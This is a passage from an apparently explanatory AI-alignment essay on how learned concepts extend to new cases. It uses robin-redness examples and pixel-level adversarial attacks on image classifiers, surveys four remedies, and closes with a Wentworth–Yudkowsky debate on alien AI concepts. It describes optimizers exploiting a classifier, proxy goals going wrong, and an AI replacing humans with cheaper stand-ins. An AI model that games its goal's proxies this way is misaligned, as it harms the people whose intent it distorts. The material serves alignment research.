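| 6 | 10 | 0.99995 | 0.0003 |
| 10 | 18 | 0.99999998 | e⁻³², or about 10⁻¹⁴ |

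An average robin gets a probability of only 0.88, because some other birds are just as red. A system that maximizes the probability of "robin" will therefore choose the reddest thing it can make over an actual robin. Nothing in the learner's data had a redness of 10, but the learner gives such a thing a probability close to 1 of being a robin. This is because the formula allows only two possibilities, and a redness of 10, though very unlikely for both, is far more likely for a robin.

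A system that maximized typicality instead would stay at 2. This is safer, but it rules out improvement. Someone who wants people to be healthy doesn't want them all to have average health. Typicality is also a strange target when there are many features. If robins vary independently in 100 features, each with a variance of 1, most robins are about ten units from the average, so a bird that was exactly average in every feature would be unlike any real robin.

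The designers could combine the two aims by subtracting a penalty for being unusual:

score = (2x − 2) − λ · (x − 2)²/2

The best value is then x = 2 + 2/λ. If λ is 1, the system aims for a redness of 4, which is redder than about 98% of robins. If λ is ¼, it aims for 10 again. The cluster doesn't determine λ, so someone has to decide how far from the cluster's center the system may go.

People who build inputs to fool image classifiers exploit a similar weakness. Changes too small for a person to notice often make a network misclassify a picture with great confidence. This can happen in a simple classifier that computes log-odds by adding up 10,000 pixel values, each weighted by 0.01 or −0.01. Randomly raising or lowering every pixel by 0.05 typically shifts the log-odds by only about 0.05, because the changes mostly cancel out. But if the direction of each change matches the sign of that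 pixel's weight, the shifts add up to 5, which multiplies the odds by almost 150.

Such pictures are very close to ordinary ones, at least when measured by pixels, so a system that searches for things a classifier accepts can find a mistake without going as far as a redness of 10. Engineers can make classifiers harder to fool by training them on altered pictures with the correct labels, but this mainly protects against the kinds of change that the training covers. Most pictures aren't made to fool a classifier, which also helps. But an AI system that searches for plans a classifier scores highly puts the classifier under the same pressure as someone trying to fool it, even if the system has no wish to deceive anyone.

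### Excluding the unfamiliar

One remedy is a conservative concept, which leaves out anything too different from the examples. The learner could form one by allowing for more possibilities than its two clusters. If the cluster for other birds were twice as wide, the log-odds of being a robin would peak at a redness of about 2.7. At a redness of 10, the log-odds would be about −19, so the learner would be almost certain that the thing was not a robin.

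A conservative concept also helps with features that never varied in training. If a system learned about happiness only from happy and sad people, its examples don't determine whether replacing people with cheerful robots would count as happiness. A conservative concept excludes the robots because every example was human.

But nearly everything is unfamiliar in some respect. If a system checks 1,000 independent features and rejects anything that falls outside the range covering 99.9% of ordinary cases on any of them, it will reject 63% of ordinary things. If the date is one of the features, it will reject everything that happens after training. Someone therefore has to specify which features may change. A system that refused to consider a new medicine because it was unfamiliar would be of limited use.

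Conservative concepts work only if the system measures familiarity by the right features and enough good outcomes resemble past ones. The concept's boundary must also stay reliable when the system searches through many plans. The system learns that boundary from examples, so the boundary may contain mistakes like those in the image classifiers. A system that considers a handful of plans probably won't find these mistakes, but one that considers trillions might.

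### Asking about ambiguous cases

When its goal might mean two different things, as it did in CoinRun, the system could instead ask people which one they meant. One answer settled the goal for every CoinRun level, which is far more efficient than having a person label each level.

This works only if the intended goal is among the candidates. Armstrong illustrates the difficulty with pictures of two handwritten digits, one above the other. In each training picture, both digits are zeros or both are ones. A person sees two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but each curve of each digit would work equally well as a feature, so there are hundreds of ways to extend the labels. Unlabelled pictures can narrow them down. If the system sees many pictures with a zero above a one, it can query whether the label depends on the top digit or the bottom one. It would have no reason to query the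 left and right halves of a digit unless it had seen them vary independently, or could predict that they would.

The system also has to notice the ambiguity before it acts, and people have to understand its question. In one thought experiment, humans serve ants by helping with things ants have concepts for, such as building bridges and defending the nest. The ants could answer questions about bridges, but not about whether the humans should take up science. People may be in the same position when a much more capable system asks them about an outcome they have no concepts for. Even people who understand the question may disagree or have no settled view. Asking someone what they mean by "honour" won't reveal which of its successor concepts they care about if they have never distinguished them.

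### Going back to the reasons

The courts extended landownership by asking what it was for, not by studying the shape of farms. An AI system could do the same by working out why people care about a concept and choosing the extension that best serves those reasons. In the corridor example, it would try to determine whether the designers wanted the agent near the right-hand end or at a certain distance from the door.

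Armstrong thinks people can sometimes extend moral concepts well. His example is the extension of "all men are created equal" to votes for women, which the men who signed that statement did not have in mind. The reasons for treating men as equals applied to women too, and people eventually accepted this.

This remedy is the most promising of the four for new dimensions, because it uses information that the old boundary leaves out. But it assumes that the system knows people's reasons, and those reasons involve concepts such as harm and convenience, which a new technology can also make ambiguous. It also assumes that the reasons agree, but some landowners presumably cared more about controlling everything above their fields than about other people's journeys. And a system that searches hard for ways to satisfy the reasons can go wrong as easily as one that searches for robins, by finding something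 that only looks like a reduction in harm.

### Relying on natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell's theorem suggests a way for a goal to survive a change of model. If "robin" is a natural latent in both the old model and the new one, a system that starts to think in terms of gene populations could recover its old concept of a robin and keep its goal. Unlike de Blanc's method, this approach doesn't require the system to match every state of one model with states of the other.

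But the theorem assumes that the two models make the same predictions, and a system usually changes its model because the new one predicts something different. As the cable example showed, models can make quite similar predictions by one measure and still have very different natural latents. The remedy is therefore most convincing when the new model explains old observations in more detail without contradicting them, as genetics does for robins.

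The theorem also does little to protect a goal that the system pursues hard. It limits how uncertain one variable leaves the other on average, and ordinary cases dominate that average, but a system optimizing for the label would seek out extreme cases. In the redness example, fewer than one robin in a quadrillion has a redness of 10 or more, so two models could disagree about every such case and add less than a trillionth of a bit to the average.

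The theorem also doesn't help much once features stop occurring together, because it covers only the distribution on which the two models agree. Yi and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about their own class of models. Two models that make the same predictions for all the attributes they have observed may disagree about new ones, unless a further assumption connects the new attributes to the old.

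### Whether a far more capable system would share our concepts

All four remedies are easier if people can still translate their concepts into the system's after it becomes much more capable. Yudkowsky had argued that an AI system would not think in human concepts at all, and that whatever was inside GPT-3, an early large language model, was probably "incredibly alien". In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth traces most of his disagreement with Yudkowsky about AI to this claim.

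Wentworth expects most human concepts to translate, but gives Yudkowsky's view a probability of perhaps 10–20%. If Yudkowsky is right, Wentworth thinks a 99% chance of disaster is reasonable. People then couldn't give a system human values or even reliable instructions, because it would have no faithful way to represent what they meant. It might care about keeping "humans" around but have a different concept of a human, and replace us with something that fits its concept and takes fewer resources to maintain.

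Yudkowsky's reply is less sweeping than the passage about GPT-3. He would not be surprised if an AI system had a recognizable concept of an electron. He expects less overlap with human concepts about what an agent can do with things, and the least overlap with reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend on the mind that uses them. His example of a reflective concept is "easy to understand". An AI system might have nothing that corresponds to effort and instead sort problems by which of seven methods solves them. He thinks human values are heavily reflective, and so is corrigibility, the disposition of a system to let people correct it or shut it down.

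The two therefore seem to disagree more about values than about robins. One commenter replied that an AI system that has to predict people would need their values in its model, even if those values are reflective. It would also benefit from knowing what people would value after further thought, much as knowing the right answer to a maths problem helps someone predict students' mistakes. This is a good reply for any system that deals with people a lot, but the commenter acknowledged that the system need not adopt those values.

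Wentworth defends the possibility of untranslatable concepts with an extreme case that he doesn't expect to occur, a system that simulates the whole world as quantum fields. The system could talk to people without using any of their concepts, by simulating what would happen after each sound it might make and choosing the sound with the best result. A critic objected that such a system could easily work out what people mean by "company" or "accept", since it could predict how they would answer any question about those words, and that it hardly matters whether the system understands them if it acts exactly as though it does.

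Another participant replied that this works only while there are people to predict. Suppose designers train the system to match a philosopher's judgments, then use it when the philosopher is absent, wanting the judgments the philosopher would have made. The system may instead have learned to predict the sound waves in the part of the room where the philosopher spoke, which gave the right answers as long as the philosopher was there. Its training didn't cover what to do when the room is empty.

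This is another case where features that usually occur together stop doing so, and it is a serious problem for a system with unlimited computing power. A real system has to summarize, and "what the philosopher believes" is a much shorter summary than a description of how the air moves, which favours Wentworth's view. But a far more capable system can store and calculate much more than people can, so the best summaries for it may not be the ones people use. All such systems might converge on the same concepts, and these might still differ from ours.

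Researchers have found directions in today's language models that correspond fairly well to human ideas such as pleasantness, which is evidence against the strongest version of Yudkowsky's claim. But these models learned from human writing, and someone who expects concepts to diverge can argue that the overlap will shrink as systems learn more from their own experiments and less from people. A critic of that view argued that a system with completely alien concepts couldn't understand our science books either, so it would have to rediscover everything through slow experiments, which would give people time to switch it off. That seems right for a system that shares none of our concepts, but a system could understand physics textbooks perfectly and still have a very different idea of what helping someone means.

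Yudkowsky suspects that more of the disagreement concerns whether current training methods can reliably give a system any intended goal, even one it has the concepts to represent. Wentworth answered that they probably agree, because he doesn't expect such training to work either. He hopes instead that researchers will find the part of a system that searches for plans and change what it searches for. The concept they chose would still have to be the right one when the system searched much harder than before.
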